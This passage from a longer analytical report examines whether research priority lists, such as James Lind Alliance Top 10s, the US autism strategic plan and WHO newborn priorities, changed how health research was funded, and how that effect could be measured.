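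Funding that matches disease burden may not match patients' priorities, so comparing a portfolio with one can't replace comparing it with the other. A funder could divide its money between diseases in exact proportion to the harm they do, yet spend all of it on drug trials that patients didn't ask for. It could also fund only Top 10 questions and still neglect a common disease that has no partnership.

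A trial on a Top 10 question could count as aligned and still not tell patients what they wanted to know. Jun and colleagues judged that only 16% of the registered dialysis trials had a main outcome important to patients, such as death, stroke or quality of life. Many others would have measured things like blood phosphate levels. The COVID-19 and pathogen databases record what each project was meant to study, but their evaluators didn't assess the projects' quality.

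The records used for these comparisons are also incomplete. Yerunkar, Hildebrand and Strech (2025), in *Towards monitoring of global health research*, checked 200 trials on tuberculosis and maternal health. Researchers had registered only 37% before the trials began, and 65% had led to a journal article, so an evaluator who relied on journals would have missed about a third of them. Funders' websites were even less useful, since only one of 20 funders published enough information to track its trials, and too few of that funder's trials met the study's date criteria to analyse.

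Funders could make these comparisons themselves, but the large ones in the UK, Canada and the United States don't appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities, according to *Identifying Common Patient-Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* (2025). In Britain this wouldn't require new categories, because Crocker and colleagues sorted 515 JLA priorities using the Health Research Classification System, which the NIHR's trial programme already applies to the projects it funds.

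The system codes both the disease and the type of research, but only the type of research would make a sensible comparison. Each partnership produces about ten priorities whether its condition affects millions of people or a few hundred, so each disease's share of the priorities mainly reflects who organised a partnership. Comparing shares by type of research could show whether, for example, studies of care and services make up a smaller share of funded research than of the priorities.

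Bish and colleagues recommend shared databases for tracking research against JLA priorities, and suggest repeating a mapping like theirs every five years. Repeating it with the same list and categories would show whether research had moved towards the priorities, which a single comparison can't do.

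## Research funding before and after a priority list

Few fields have funding figures from both before and after a priority list, sorted into the same categories. Autism research, newborn health and comparative effectiveness research (which tests treatments against one another) come closest.

Even where funding changed, the priority list may not be the reason. A bigger budget can pay for more of everything. Campaigners can win money directly, a discovery can open up new work, and the people who classify grants can move them between categories.

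### Autism in the UK

For *What should autism research focus upon?* (2014), Pellicano, Dinsmore and Charman asked 1,517 autistic adults, relatives, practitioners and researchers to rate 13 research questions. All four groups placed improving life skills and making public services meet autistic people's needs among their top three. They all rated genetic causes, environmental causes and how common autism is as the lowest three.

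UK funders spent almost £21 million on autism research between 2007 and 2011. Of this, 56% went to biology, brain and cognition, 18% to treatments and interventions, 5% to services and 1% to societal issues. The mismatch between spending and priorities may be a little smaller than it looks, because relatives, practitioners and researchers also gave very high ratings to a question about how autistic people think and learn, and studies of cognition belong to the category that received 56%.

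The JLA partnership on autism, led by the charity Autistica, published its Top 10 in 2016. Its leading items were interventions for mental health, interventions for communication and language, and social care, according to *What are the autism research priorities of autistic adults in Scotland?*

Emerson, Pellicano and colleagues (2023) report in *A portfolio analysis of autism research funding in Aotearoa New Zealand 2007–2021* that biology received 64% of UK autism funding in 2016. That share was eight percentage points higher than in the earlier review, although the 2014 survey's findings supported a reduction. But 2016 is too early to judge the effect of the Top 10, which came out that year, and probably too early to judge the effect of the survey. The 2016 figure also covers only 59 grants, so a few large awards could account for the difference.

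Total funding grew over the same period from an average of about £4.2 million a year to $14.8 million, or roughly £11 million. If the two reviews counted grants in similar ways, funding for everything except biology roughly doubled, from about £1.8 million a year to about £4 million, even though its share fell.

Some later funding went to services research. NHS England's *The five-year NHS autism research strategy update, one year on* reports that one innovation programme invested over £900,000 in research on health services for autism and learning disability. UK funders spent close to that amount on autism services research from 2007 to 2011 in total, but the newer figure also includes learning disability. NHS England describes the programme's aim as meeting the most pressing needs of the health service, so the Top 10 may have had little influence on this spending.

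Whether funding matches priorities also depends on whose priorities are used. Autistic adults rated research into the best ways to treat core symptoms 3.77 out of 5 on average, while relatives rated it 4.53, the widest disagreement in the survey. The autistic adults in the Scottish study put treatments and interventions among their bottom three topics. More money for interventions could therefore bring funding closer to what parents want and further from what autistic people want.

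### Autism in the United States

The US has a much longer series of funding data. The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee (IACC) advises the federal government, and its members include officials from the agencies that fund the research. The committee published its first strategic plan in 2009, with objectives for each of six areas, and later added a seventh area. Its portfolio reports match grants to those objectives and show how much each area received.

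Pellicano and colleagues report that in 2008, the year before the plan, 37% of autism research funding went to risk factors, 24% to treatments and interventions, 18% to biology, 13% to diagnosis, 5% to lifespan issues and 1% to services. Biology's share rose to 30% by 2012, according to Disability Scoop's *Autism Research Puts Limited Focus On Services, Lifespan Issues*, and to 42% by 2018, according to The Transmitter's *Autism research funding rises but still falls short of goals*.

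| Year | Total funding | Projects | Biology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $222 million | 731 | 18% |
| 2012 | $332 million | 1,312 | 30% |
| 2016 | $364 million | 1,360 | 35% |
| 2018 | $394 million | 1,543 | 42% |
| 2020 | $419 million | 1,573 | 45% |

About three-quarters of the growth in annual funding between 2008 and 2020 went to biology. Biology was one of the plan's areas, so this doesn't mean that funders ignored the plan. New science may explain part of the increase. Once geneticists have linked a gene to autism, for instance, finding out what the gene does counts as biology rather than research on risk factors.

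Together, however, those two categories received 55% of the funding in 2008. In fiscal year 2024 they received 54% of the autism money from three federal health agencies, according to the charity Autism Speaks, which finds the same concentration in 2025 and 2026. The balance between basic science and everything else had hardly changed in 16 years. The comparison is rough, because the 2008 figure includes private foundations and the 2024 figure leaves out the Department of Education and other funders of research on services.

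The plan did much better by another measure, progress on its objectives, but this is a weak test of whether it changed funding. IACC reports that 76 of the 78 objectives (97%) in the 2011 version were partly or fully complete by 2015. By 2020 every objective in the next plan had funded projects, which IACC takes as a sign that funders considered its priorities worthy of investment. But there were 1,410 projects in 2015, or about 18 for every objective, so most objectives would probably have had some research without a plan. The agencies had also helped to write the plan, so they may have been recommending what they already meant to fund. Organization for Autism Research's *Federal Research Funding and the IACC* relays an official's comment that the agencies' involvement gives the recommendations built-in support from them.

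A 2017 recommendation should be more revealing because it named areas for funders to favour: treatments and interventions, evidence-based services, and lifespan issues. In *Patterns of US federal autism research funding during 2017–2019* (2021), Emerson and colleagues examined subsequent grants from the three largest federal funders. They report that the combined share for biology and risk factors fell from 55% in 2017 to 43% in 2018 and 39% in 2019. Services still received only 5% over the period, and lifespan issues 2.5%.

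Most of the drop came within a year, which may be too soon for it to be a response to the recommendation. Autism Speaks points out that grant planning at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, typically takes two years or more. In the committee's own portfolio, which covers more agencies and private foundations, biology's share rose between 2017 and 2018. Because the two series move in opposite directions, it's hard to credit the recommendation with a shift.

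The total depended heavily on federal budgets. The first plan appeared just before Congress passed the 2009 stimulus act, which added $64 million to autism research that year and $60 million the next. IACC says these funds helped to fill gaps in its plan, and Pellicano and colleagues report that spending was more evenly spread in 2010 than before. This is perhaps the best evidence in the autism figures that the plan had an effect of its own, since agencies had new money and a published list of gaps. But the 2010 analysis attributed the more even spread partly to better reporting of projects, which would change the shares even if the research stayed the same.

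When the stimulus ended, the total fell from $409 million to $300 million. It fell by another $26 million in 2013, and Disability Scoop's *Autism Research Funding Declines* (2017) reports that an NIH budget cut was the likely cause. The committee later set a goal of doubling the 2015 budget by 2020, but funding rose by 22%. In early 2025, NIH spending on autism was 26% below its usual level for those months, according to a Reuters analysis described in Disability Scoop's *NIH Autism Research Funding Down 26% Under Trump, Analysis Shows*.

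Before the plan, Congress had also passed the Combating Autism Act after campaigning by families and charities. The act authorised $950 million over five years. Private donors had their own interests, and in 2013 the Simons Foundation and Autism Speaks supplied nearly all of the private money.

Reclassifying grants can change these figures as much as a decade of new grants. Autism Speaks sorted the 2024 grants in two ways. When each grant could belong to only one category, biology and risk factors had 54% of the money. When a grant could have several labels, 74% of the money went to grants that counted at least partly as foundational research. One search term also wrongly labelled 103 records as research on conditions that occur alongside autism, because it matched the name of a federal monitoring programme. The charity later removed the term.

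Other countries offer a rough comparison. In 2016 biology received 35% of autism funding in the US, 40% in Canada and 64% in the UK. The lower American share may not be due to the American plan, since it was only 18% before the plan. All three countries also had the same gaps, in services and lifespan research, according to IACC (2018). *A Portfolio Analysis of Autism Research Funding in Australia, 2008-2017* (2019) found that the pattern of funding there shifted after 2013, when a dedicated autism research centre opened. A centre can affect research in ways that a priority list can't, such as by hiring researchers.

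### Newborn health and stillbirth

*Research funding for newborn health and stillbirths, 2011–20* (Agravat, Loucaides and colleagues, 2023) covers the years before and after WHO published its newborn research priorities in 2014. The team searched a database of more than six million grants and sorted the relevant ones by topic and type of research. Because the same team sorted every year's grants by the same rules, without seeing the funder or the amount, reclassification is much less of a concern than in the autism series.

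Funding for grants with at least one recipient in a low- or middle-income country nearly tripled, after adjusting for inflation:

| Topic | 2011 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn infections | $6.8 million (29%) | $32.7 million (48%) |
| Small and vulnerable newborns | $2.7 million (12%) | $10.5 million (15%) |
| Stillbirth | $0.6 million (3%) | $2.8 million (4%) |
| All newborn and stillbirth research | $23.5 million | $68.2 million |

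Total funding rose, and its distribution across topics changed. Research on infections accounted for 58% of the increase. Funding for stillbirth research more than quadrupled but remained very small relative to the about 1.9 million stillbirths each year.

It is unknown whether poorer countries received a larger share of the world's newborn research money, because the worldwide figures cover only 2019 and 2020. In those years, major funders awarded $577 million a year, 7% of which went to institutions in low- and middle-income countries. Even the $68.2 million overstates what those countries received, because it includes money for partners in rich countries, who received about a third of the funding for these grants over the decade.

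The growth in infection research only loosely matches the WHO list. Several of the list's priorities concerned infection. The experts had mainly asked how to get known treatments to more families, but Agravat and colleagues found that most infection research was observational, meaning it recorded what happened to babies without testing a treatment or service. One priority, training community health workers to treat sepsis at home, still had no adequate research in 2022, after infection funding had grown almost fivefold.

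Implementation research, which would answer such questions, received $13.9 million over the decade, or 2.9% of the funding for grants that included poorer countries. Major funders gave it 4% of their worldwide awards in 2019 and 2020. Its share was still very low, but these figures don't show whether it rose after 2014.

The table may leave out some of the money most closely connected to the list. Yoshida traced grants worth more than $20 million to the list, but they went to WHO, which Agravat and colleagues generally counted as a recipient in a high-income country. A grant that named only WHO would therefore be left out, even if all the research took place in Africa and Asia. The omission could be large, since $20 million is more than the table's grants provided for implementation research in ten years.

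The other explanations for the growth are also strong. WHO's Every Newborn Action Plan, a campaign to reduce newborn deaths and stillbirths, dates from the same year as the research list, so it is hard to tell whether funders were responding to the plan or the list. The Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, which harmed babies whose mothers caught the virus in pregnancy, may have drawn money towards research on infections. Some of the growth could also come from funders reporting more of their grants. Chinese and Brazilian funders made three-quarters of the awards, but these were mostly small, so better reporting in those two countries probably can't explain much of the increase.

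Total funding that rose between 2011 and 2020 may have been rising just as fast before the list appeared. To show a change in the trend, an evaluator would need figures on the listed questions for several years before and after 2014. Agravat and colleagues sorted grants by cause of death and type of research, which suits their purpose but doesn't separate the 20 priorities from the rest.

### Comparative effectiveness research in the United States

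In February 2009 the US stimulus act set aside $1.1 billion for comparative effectiveness research and asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to recommend how to spend part of it. California Healthline's *U.S. Panel Lists Priorities for Comparative Effectiveness Research* reports that the institute's panel chose 100 topics from about 2,600 suggestions. The panel published them that summer in four ranked groups of 25.

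The recommendations applied to $400 million controlled by the health secretary. Another $400 million went to the NIH and $300 million to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), according to the Government Accountability Office's *HHS Research Awards* (2011). The panel had recommended randomised trials for 49 of the 100 topics, which can cost tens of millions of dollars each, according to American Medical News (2009). At $20 million each, 49 trials would cost $980 million, more than twice the $400 million the list was meant to guide.

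The agencies also had to spend quickly. AHRQ received $474 million, including part of the secretary's money, and had to commit it by September 2010, about 15 months after the list appeared. GAO's *Comparative Effectiveness* (2012) describes how AHRQ used its standard peer review and its own priority areas, many of which were activities such as training researchers and finding gaps in evidence. According to GAO's *National Institutes of Health*, the NIH also considered where the money would go, whether it would create jobs and whether projects could make progress within two years. A long trial on one of the institute's topics would have fit these rules poorly.

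Applied Clinical Trials reported at the time that a federal council was supposed to monitor how well the grants met the institute's priorities. Esposito, Yong and colleagues (2014), in *The ARRA Investment in CER*, later evaluated more than 420 projects. About $524 million went to producing or summarising evidence and $302 million to data infrastructure. Most of the rest went to training, methods and spreading results. More than three-quarters of the projects addressed at least one priority population, condition or type of intervention.

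This apparently good match relied on categories as broad as cancer, cardiovascular disease, and racial or ethnic minorities, so a project could qualify without addressing any of the 100 questions. The consultancy Avalere Health also concluded that the NIH was "generally following" the priorities, according to Pink Sheet's *NIH Comparative Effectiveness Funding Covers Wide Range Of Subjects*. Benner, Morrison and colleagues (2010), in *An evaluation of recent federal spending on comparative effectiveness research*, were less satisfied and wanted more emphasis on experiments.

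Congress created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) in 2010 to fund this kind of research, which made a more exact check possible. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Health Care*, Tanden, Emanuel and colleagues (2014) compared PCORI's first 284 awards with the 25 highest-priority topics. Only 34 awards (12%) addressed one of those topics, and 11 of the 34 were about how to spread research findings. Thirteen topics, including obesity prevention in schools and treatments for atrial fibrillation, had no study.

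Two years later, Emanuel, Spiro and Huelskoetter repeated the exercise in *Re-evaluating the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute* (2016). Among the newer awards, the share of grants that matched the 25 topics had fallen to 4%, but their share of the money had risen from 14% to 18.5%. PCORI was funding larger studies, and it was also making many small awards for conferences and similar events, which probably lowered the share of grants. Its budget was also growing, so funding for these topics rose from about $65 million in the first period to about $170 million in the second, which was somewhat longer.

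PCORI answered that its studies had addressed 72% of the top 25 topics and 62% of all 100. Emanuel and colleagues put the top 25 topics' share of its funding at 16% overall. Both can be true, as with the autism plan's objectives, because PCORI counted topics and Emanuel and colleagues measured money. A funder that wants to look responsive will prefer to count topics.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as comparative effectiveness research. PCORI said 71% of its money went to it, but Emanuel and colleagues said 51%, mainly because they excluded most studies of communication and decision aids. The critics weren't neutral either. They worked for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and some of the people who wrote its 2014 report had helped draft the law behind PCORI and wanted it to fund more comparisons of treatments. By the critics' measure, such comparisons rose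 from 37% of funding to 58% in the next two years, and their criticism could have contributed to the rise.

There is no proper baseline, because nobody sorted spending from before 2009 by the institute's 100 topics. The rise in total spending clearly came from Congress. AHRQ's regular budget for comparative effectiveness research was $50 million in 2009 and $21 million in each of the next two years, so its work in this area would have shrunk without the stimulus, whatever the institute recommended. PCORI was also legally required to set its own priorities, and it chose five broad areas instead of adopting the 100 topics.

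PCORI's next large calls show how a funder can move towards the kind of research a list recommends without adopting most of its topics. In 2016 PCORI announced up to $172 million for studies of treatment-resistant depression, long-term opioid use, blood-clot drugs, multiple sclerosis and low back pain. Only back pain, with up to $22 million, was in the institute's top 25. The new blood-clot drugs mostly reached American patients after the institute published its list, so its panel could hardly have known which comparisons doctors would need by 2016.

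## Testing whether the list was the cause

A funding series can show that money moved after a list appeared, but the people who write lists often know where their field is heading. Suppose a field has 100 possible research questions and researchers already plan to study 20 of them. A panel lists ten questions, including six of those 20. If only the planned studies get funded and nobody reads the list, 60% of the listed questions will be funded, compared with 16% of the others (14 of 90). These numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic for CHNRI lists because many of the scorers are active researchers in the field.

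Comparing listed questions with the average unlisted question can also understate the list's influence. Patients may list a question precisely because nobody is studying it, and such a question would have had a poor chance of funding without the list.

Comparing a field with its own past avoids some of these problems. *Iran's research prioritization* compared 5,049 trials in the country's registry with national health priorities that the health ministry had drawn up from 2008. The priorities covered 56% of the trials on communicable diseases and 33% of the much larger number on non-communicable diseases. The paper found no statistically significant increase in how closely trials followed the priorities in the five years from 2009, compared with the five years before. The list may have had no effect, but the figures would look the same if researchers were moving away from these topics for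 other reasons and the list slowed them down.

A comparison group would help show whether a list changed what was funded, but a limited search of the web, PubMed and arXiv found no study that compared listed questions with similar unlisted ones, or fields that had lists with similar fields that didn't. People who study priority setting still describe evaluating its effects as work to be done. *What do we know about evidence-informed priority setting processes*, an overview of reviews, suggests evaluating whether priorities have informed research or its funding. *How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research?*, a case study of tuberculosis, recommends checking whether investment changed in line with the recommendations.

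The closest causal evidence comes from studies of offering scientists money to work on a topic and of lobbying the politicians who set a funder's budget, both stronger ways to steer research than a priority list.

### What it costs to move a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. The NIH funds mostly researcher-led projects, but it also commissions research through requests for applications, which set money aside for a topic it has chosen. Scientists can ignore these requests and apply to the open competitions instead, so Myers could infer from their choices how much they mind changing topic.

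Myers used an algorithm to measure how similar each request was to each scientist's earlier papers. The algorithm gives more weight to rare shared terms, so two documents that both discuss dengue count as closer than two that both discuss patients. Myers then modelled each scientist's decision to apply, using the similarity score, the money on offer and the number of competitors the scientist could expect. The data covered 20 million scientist-request pairs. On average, a scientist applied to about one request in 1,800.

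A request's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected applications much more than the money on offer. In one version of the model, a request one standard deviation closer to that work raised the chance of an application by 16 to 18 in 10,000, compared with 2 to 4 in 10,000 for one standard deviation more money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

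Myers calculated from these two responses that getting a scientist to move one standard deviation away from familiar work takes about four times the expected funding. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change in direction "a qualitatively small difference". For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that change is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

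Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can quadruple it without offering grants four times as large. A scientist with a 10% chance of winning a $1 million grant has expected funding of $100,000, and a 40% chance would raise that to $400,000. Setting money aside for a neglected question could therefore attract scientists partly by reducing the competition.

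The estimate depends on which topics the NIH chose. Staff told Myers that they used these requests to fill gaps in the portfolio, and scientists may have left some of those gaps because they disliked the work. If so, the calculated price includes some compensation for unattractive topics and is too high for an average change of direction. But many questions on priority lists are also neglected, so the higher figure may be more relevant to them.

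A list with no money attached doesn't change expected funding, unless reviewers favour applicants who cite it. On these estimates, it should mostly attract researchers whose work is already very close to the listed question. That fits the interviews by Staley and colleagues, who heard of no researcher changing plans because of a Top 10. However, Myers studied offers of money, and a list might persuade people in other ways. The closest thing to an unfunded list in the NIH system is a program announcement, which invites work on a topic and usually sets no money aside. Myers left most of them out because their formats vary so much.

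Paying scientists to change topics can still be worthwhile. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because the scientists who pursue these grants are more productive. However, the funder also has to find reviewers who care about the priority. According to the tuberculosis case study, academic reviewers may shift money within a priority area towards filling gaps in knowledge and away from studies with practical use for patients.

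### When Congress names a disease

Lobbyists for a disease have similar aims to the organisers of a Top 10, but usually have more political power. Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can private money buy public science?*, studied lobbying and NIH grants for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. Lobbying was associated with more "soft earmarks", passages in the reports accompanying spending bills that urge the NIH to support research on a particular disease. Like a priority list, a soft earmark names a topic without attaching money to it.

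Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all diseases in the same year. This removes the effect of permanent differences between diseases, such as one being deadlier or better known than another. They also adjusted for deaths, publications and earlier grants. The coefficients below link earmarks to the logarithm of NIH funding in the following year. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

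| Type of new NIH grant | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.054 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Solicited by the NIH | 0.165 | 0.05 to 0.28 |
| Proposed by researchers | 0.047 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

The appendix describes the earmark variable both as a plain count and as the logarithm of the count. If the model uses the plain count, one more earmark was associated with about 18% more solicited funding. If it uses the logarithm, doubling the number of earmarks was associated with roughly 12% more.

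Hegde and Sampat conclude that earmarks are related only to solicited grants, which make up less than a third of the NIH's total. The table supports this less firmly than it appears to, because the estimate for researcher-led grants isn't clearly different from zero but its interval overlaps the one for solicited grants. Some of the rise in solicited funding may also be relabelling. If the NIH announces an interest in a disease, a scientist who was going to apply anyway may apply under the announcement, which raises the solicited total without any new research. Relabelling would not affect the figure for all new grants, which is small and uncertain.

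Scientific advances are another possible explanation. Scientists discovered the gene behind Rett syndrome in 1999, and annual publications on it rose from 54 in 2000 to 122 in 2001. A discovery like that gives campaigners something to tell Congress and scientists new experiments to propose, so earmarks and grants could rise together even if neither caused the other. Adjusting for publications only partly solves this, because they often appear after the grant applications. According to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, the overall effect of lobbying and earmarks was between 3% and 15% of new NIH spending on rare diseases.

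The sociologist Rachel Best found a larger association in a 2012 study of 53 diseases over 19 years. For every $1,000 that advocates spent on lobbying, a disease received on average $25,000 more in federal research funding the following year, according to a report quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013). The same report says that cause and effect are impossible to separate. Patient groups may spend most on lobbying when they can see money coming. Best's data also suggested that by presenting patients as helpless victims, advocates may have reduced funding for diseases that people blame on the patient's way of life.

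Even if lobbying caused all of these increases, a priority list would probably do less. Congress sets the NIH's budget, so NIH officials have a strong reason to respond when it names a disease. A funder that ignores a Top 10 usually risks little more than annoying a charity. Even when the NIH responds, it may not deliver quite what Congress asked for. Myers describes how Congress requested research on Zika, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call for measures against many pathogens. JLA questions can get lost in combined calls in the same way.

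Lobbying also steers money towards a disease, whereas most JLA lists are meant to influence which questions about a disease researchers study. Campaigners could use a Top 10 to win more money for dialysis research, but the NIH could then spend all of it on blood chemistry rather than on the study of itching that patients wanted.

### Comparing tenth place with eleventh

A JLA workshop ranks more questions than it puts in the Top 10, so evaluators could test the list's effect by comparing the questions that finished eighth, ninth and tenth in each partnership with those that finished eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth. All six went through the same surveys and evidence check, and workshop participants judged them about equally important, but the partnership announces only the first three as priorities. If those three later attract more research than the other three, being on the list is a plausible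 reason.

Small accidents can determine which questions make the list. *Defining Priorities for Future Research* reports that the organisers of the British kidney transplant partnership planned for about 25 people at their final workshop, but illness and work commitments reduced the number to 20. If the other five had attended, the tenth and eleventh questions could easily have swapped places.

Tatum found that 17% of Top 10 questions led to funded research and that higher-ranked ones did better, but the sample contained no questions from outside the Top 10. Suppose evaluators took the three questions just inside and the three just outside the Top 10 from each of 50 partnerships, giving 150 questions in each group, and found that 17% of those just inside were funded, compared with 12% of those just outside. The 12% is invented, and the 17% assumes that questions near the bottom of a Top 10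 would match Tatum's average.

difference = 17% − 12% = 5 percentage points

standard error = √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 150 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 150) ≈ 4.1 points

95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 4.1 ≈ −3 to +13 points

The result would be consistent with the list having no effect, but also with it doubling a question's chance of funding. If the true difference were 5 points, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

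Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is called 80% power. The number of questions needed on each side is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 770

At three questions a side, that means some 260 partnerships. The JLA has published lists from just over 150, and even using all of them would give only a 57% chance of detecting the difference. Larger effects are much easier to find. If 12% of the questions just outside the Top 10 are funded, the requirements are roughly:

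| Funded just inside | Questions per side | Partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 770 | 260 |
| 20% | 330 | 110 |
| 24% | 160 | 50 |
| 30% | 80 | 25 |

So 50 partnerships would be enough to find out whether a place in the Top 10 doubles a question's chance of being funded. That alone would justify the study, since some organisers presumably hope for an effect that large.

These figures assume that all questions are independent, but questions from the same partnership are clustered. If a charity promotes its Top 10, for example, all three questions just inside the line may benefit. A correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the number of questions needed to detect a 5-point difference by 20%, to about 920 on each side of the line, or about 310 partnerships. Anything that helps a partnership's questions equally on both sides, such as a busy research field, cancels out in the comparison, which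 offsets some of this increase.

Evaluators could study fewer partnerships by using more questions from each. With five questions on each side of the Top 10 cutoff, they would need about 155 partnerships, before allowing for clustering. But the sixth and fifteenth questions are less alike than the tenth and eleventh, and a question's rank may predict funding for reasons unrelated to the list. Suppose the chance of funding falls by one percentage point with each place down the shortlist. Questions 6 to 10 would then have a chance of funding 5 points higher on average than questions 11 to 15, even if nobody saw the Top 10. With three questions on each side, the gap would be 3 points. Evaluators would therefore have to estimate this steady decline and test for an extra drop between tenth and eleventh place, which requires still more data.

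The questions also overlap. A trial that addresses the ninth question may partly answer the twelfth, and counting it for both would make the list's effect look smaller. The kidney transplant organisers noticed a lot of overlap between their questions and those from earlier exercises in other countries, though the priorities differed. A question that just missed one Top 10 may therefore be near the top of another. Evaluators could exclude overlapping pairs, but that would shrink a sample that is already too small.

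Some partnerships publish the whole shortlist, including the near misses. If a funder works from all 25 questions, the exercise might influence a lot of research even though the comparison finds no difference between the top ten and the near misses. It would be sensible to analyse these partnerships separately from those that publish only ten questions, where any difference should be larger.

Fixed budgets could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose 14.5% of the questions in each group would have been funded without a list, and a charity then moves money from some of the near misses to questions in the Top 10. Funding could rise to 17% of the Top 10 questions and fall to 12% of the near misses, with no change in the total amount of research on shortlisted questions. The list would have changed which questions got studied, but only half of the 5-point difference would be a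 gain for the Top 10.

For this test, researchers would have to search registries and grant databases for every question in the same way and over the same number of years, preferably without knowing which questions made the list. The organisers' own records wouldn't be enough, because organisers have little reason to track questions that just missed the list. The researchers would also need the full workshop rankings. If participants argued over the final places in the last session, the ranking from just before that session would be a fairer starting point, since people may have argued hardest for questions they already intended to study.

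A null result would apply only to the bottom of the list. A funder that reads no further than the third question, for example, would treat the tenth and eleventh alike. The comparison would also miss anything that benefits the whole field, such as a new research network.

Choosing questions at random would remove many of these difficulties. A charity with 20 shortlisted questions that it considers equally important could draw ten by lot, publish only those and put its staff time into them. The chosen questions would then have no systematic advantage from the start, although overlap and fixed budgets would remain a problem. Patients who had spent a year on the exercise might reasonably object to a lottery, so it would suit questions ranked almost equally better than those at the top of the list.

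Survey experiments are cheaper. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics a hypothetical grant, randomly varied its terms and asked how it would influence their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not researchers without tenure. Evaluators could describe one funding opportunity to many researchers and tell a random half that the question came from a Top 10. The answers would show only what researchers expect to do, but a few hundred replies could show whether a place on the list affects their interest. The same experiment with grant reviewers would test whether citing a Top 10 helps an application.

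## Arrangements that tie money to a priority list

A Top 10 with no money attached depends on people choosing to act on it, and Myers's estimates suggest that few scientists will move far from familiar work unless the funding is much better. Some funders have tied their spending to a list, through arrangements that range from an informal promise to an act of parliament.

Bish and colleagues report that British funders of childhood cancer research have expressed an informal commitment to seeing all 23 priorities on the JLA's children's cancer list addressed, but when they mapped grants against the list, they found a substantial mismatch. A joint promise like this doesn't settle which funder will pay for which question, so each can wait for another to fund the unpopular ones.

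### The NIHR's rolling call

The NIHR runs a rolling call for research on JLA priorities, repeating the same invitation at successive deadlines. The call's reference number in the listing *NIHR funding opportunities* suggests that it began in 2022 or earlier. It first appears in that listing under a programme that tests whether treatments work and how. At least five other NIHR programmes have offered it since, covering small studies for patients' benefit, preparatory work, large sets of linked projects, trials, and the delivery of care. The call was still open in the summer of 2026. MESA's *NIHR Call for Applications* (2026) gives an August deadline for one programme, and Fuse's *Funding opportunities* listed another as current in July.

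The rules are loose. Dementia Researcher's *Programme Development Grants* reproduces one programme's 2026 rules, which let a project address any JLA priority as long as the applicant names the partnership and the work fits the programme. With over 150 partnerships and about ten priorities each, applicants have some 1,500 questions to choose from, and many are as broad as the scoliosis one. The NIHR labels this money commissioned, but the call works more like researcher-led funding with an entry condition, because the NIHR hasn't specified a question in the usual sense. Applicants can also game this condition as easily as a charity's tick-box, which it closely resembles.

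The published rules don't mention any money reserved for JLA priorities either. NIHR's *Research for Patient Benefit* (2025), the text of one funding round, sets the same £500,000 limit and deadlines for JLA projects as for researcher-led ones. The programme also invited projects on regional priorities and on gaps in official treatment guidance, so a JLA priority was one of several ways to show that a question mattered. In October 2025 a different programme ran its JLA strand inside a competition with ring-fenced money, but that money was for under-represented disciplines, according to Health and Care Research Wales' *Programme Grants for Applied Research* (2025).

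The NIHR also uses the call to highlight particular lists, though applicants don't have to follow them. In March 2025 it highlighted a partnership on digital technology in mental health care that had started in 2018. It was quicker with addiction, where the Top 10 came out in May 2025 and the NIHR highlighted it in a 2026 round.

For palliative care, the NIHR did some of the work needed to narrow a Top 10. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* describes how the NIHR picked out four priorities, including how to help people die well at home. The NIHR then suggested interventions that a trial could evaluate, such as hospice care at home, training for staff and carers, and better management of patients who take many medicines.

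Marie Curie, the charity that led the palliative care partnership, has made a firmer commitment to the same list. In June 2026 it opened a £500,000 scheme for research on care close to home, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Marie Curie announces £500,000 “care close to home” research funding*. Each project can receive up to £150,000, so the scheme could fund three at the maximum size. The sum is small compared with the cost of a national trial, but it is reserved for proposals on that theme.

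The NIHR doesn't report in its call documents how many applications or awards the JLA call has produced. The nearest figures are for a related call, which funds research recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the body that writes guidance for the health service. NICE reports 80 applications and 16 funded studies, worth £29 million. The largest grant it describes, £3.65 million for a study of severe bleeding in childbirth, was the biggest that the NIHR's care delivery programme had ever made.

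A rolling call can lead to large studies, but the £29 million isn't necessarily extra research on NICE's questions. NICE's *Better research, faster* reports that the NIHR had awarded over £131 million to such projects between 2002 and the call's launch in April 2021. At that rate, about £7 million a year, the NIHR would have awarded £29 million in roughly four years without a rolling call. The JLA call may do worse than the NICE one, because patients and clinicians in a workshop tend to write broader questions than guideline committees do.

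The NIHR could use its existing records to compare the success rates of JLA and researcher-led applications in a programme that offers both strands at the same deadline. If the rates were the same, the JLA label would probably make little difference to applicants' chances, although the two groups may differ in other ways. The NIHR could also ask winners of JLA awards when they first had the idea for their project.

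### Commissioned and researcher-led trials

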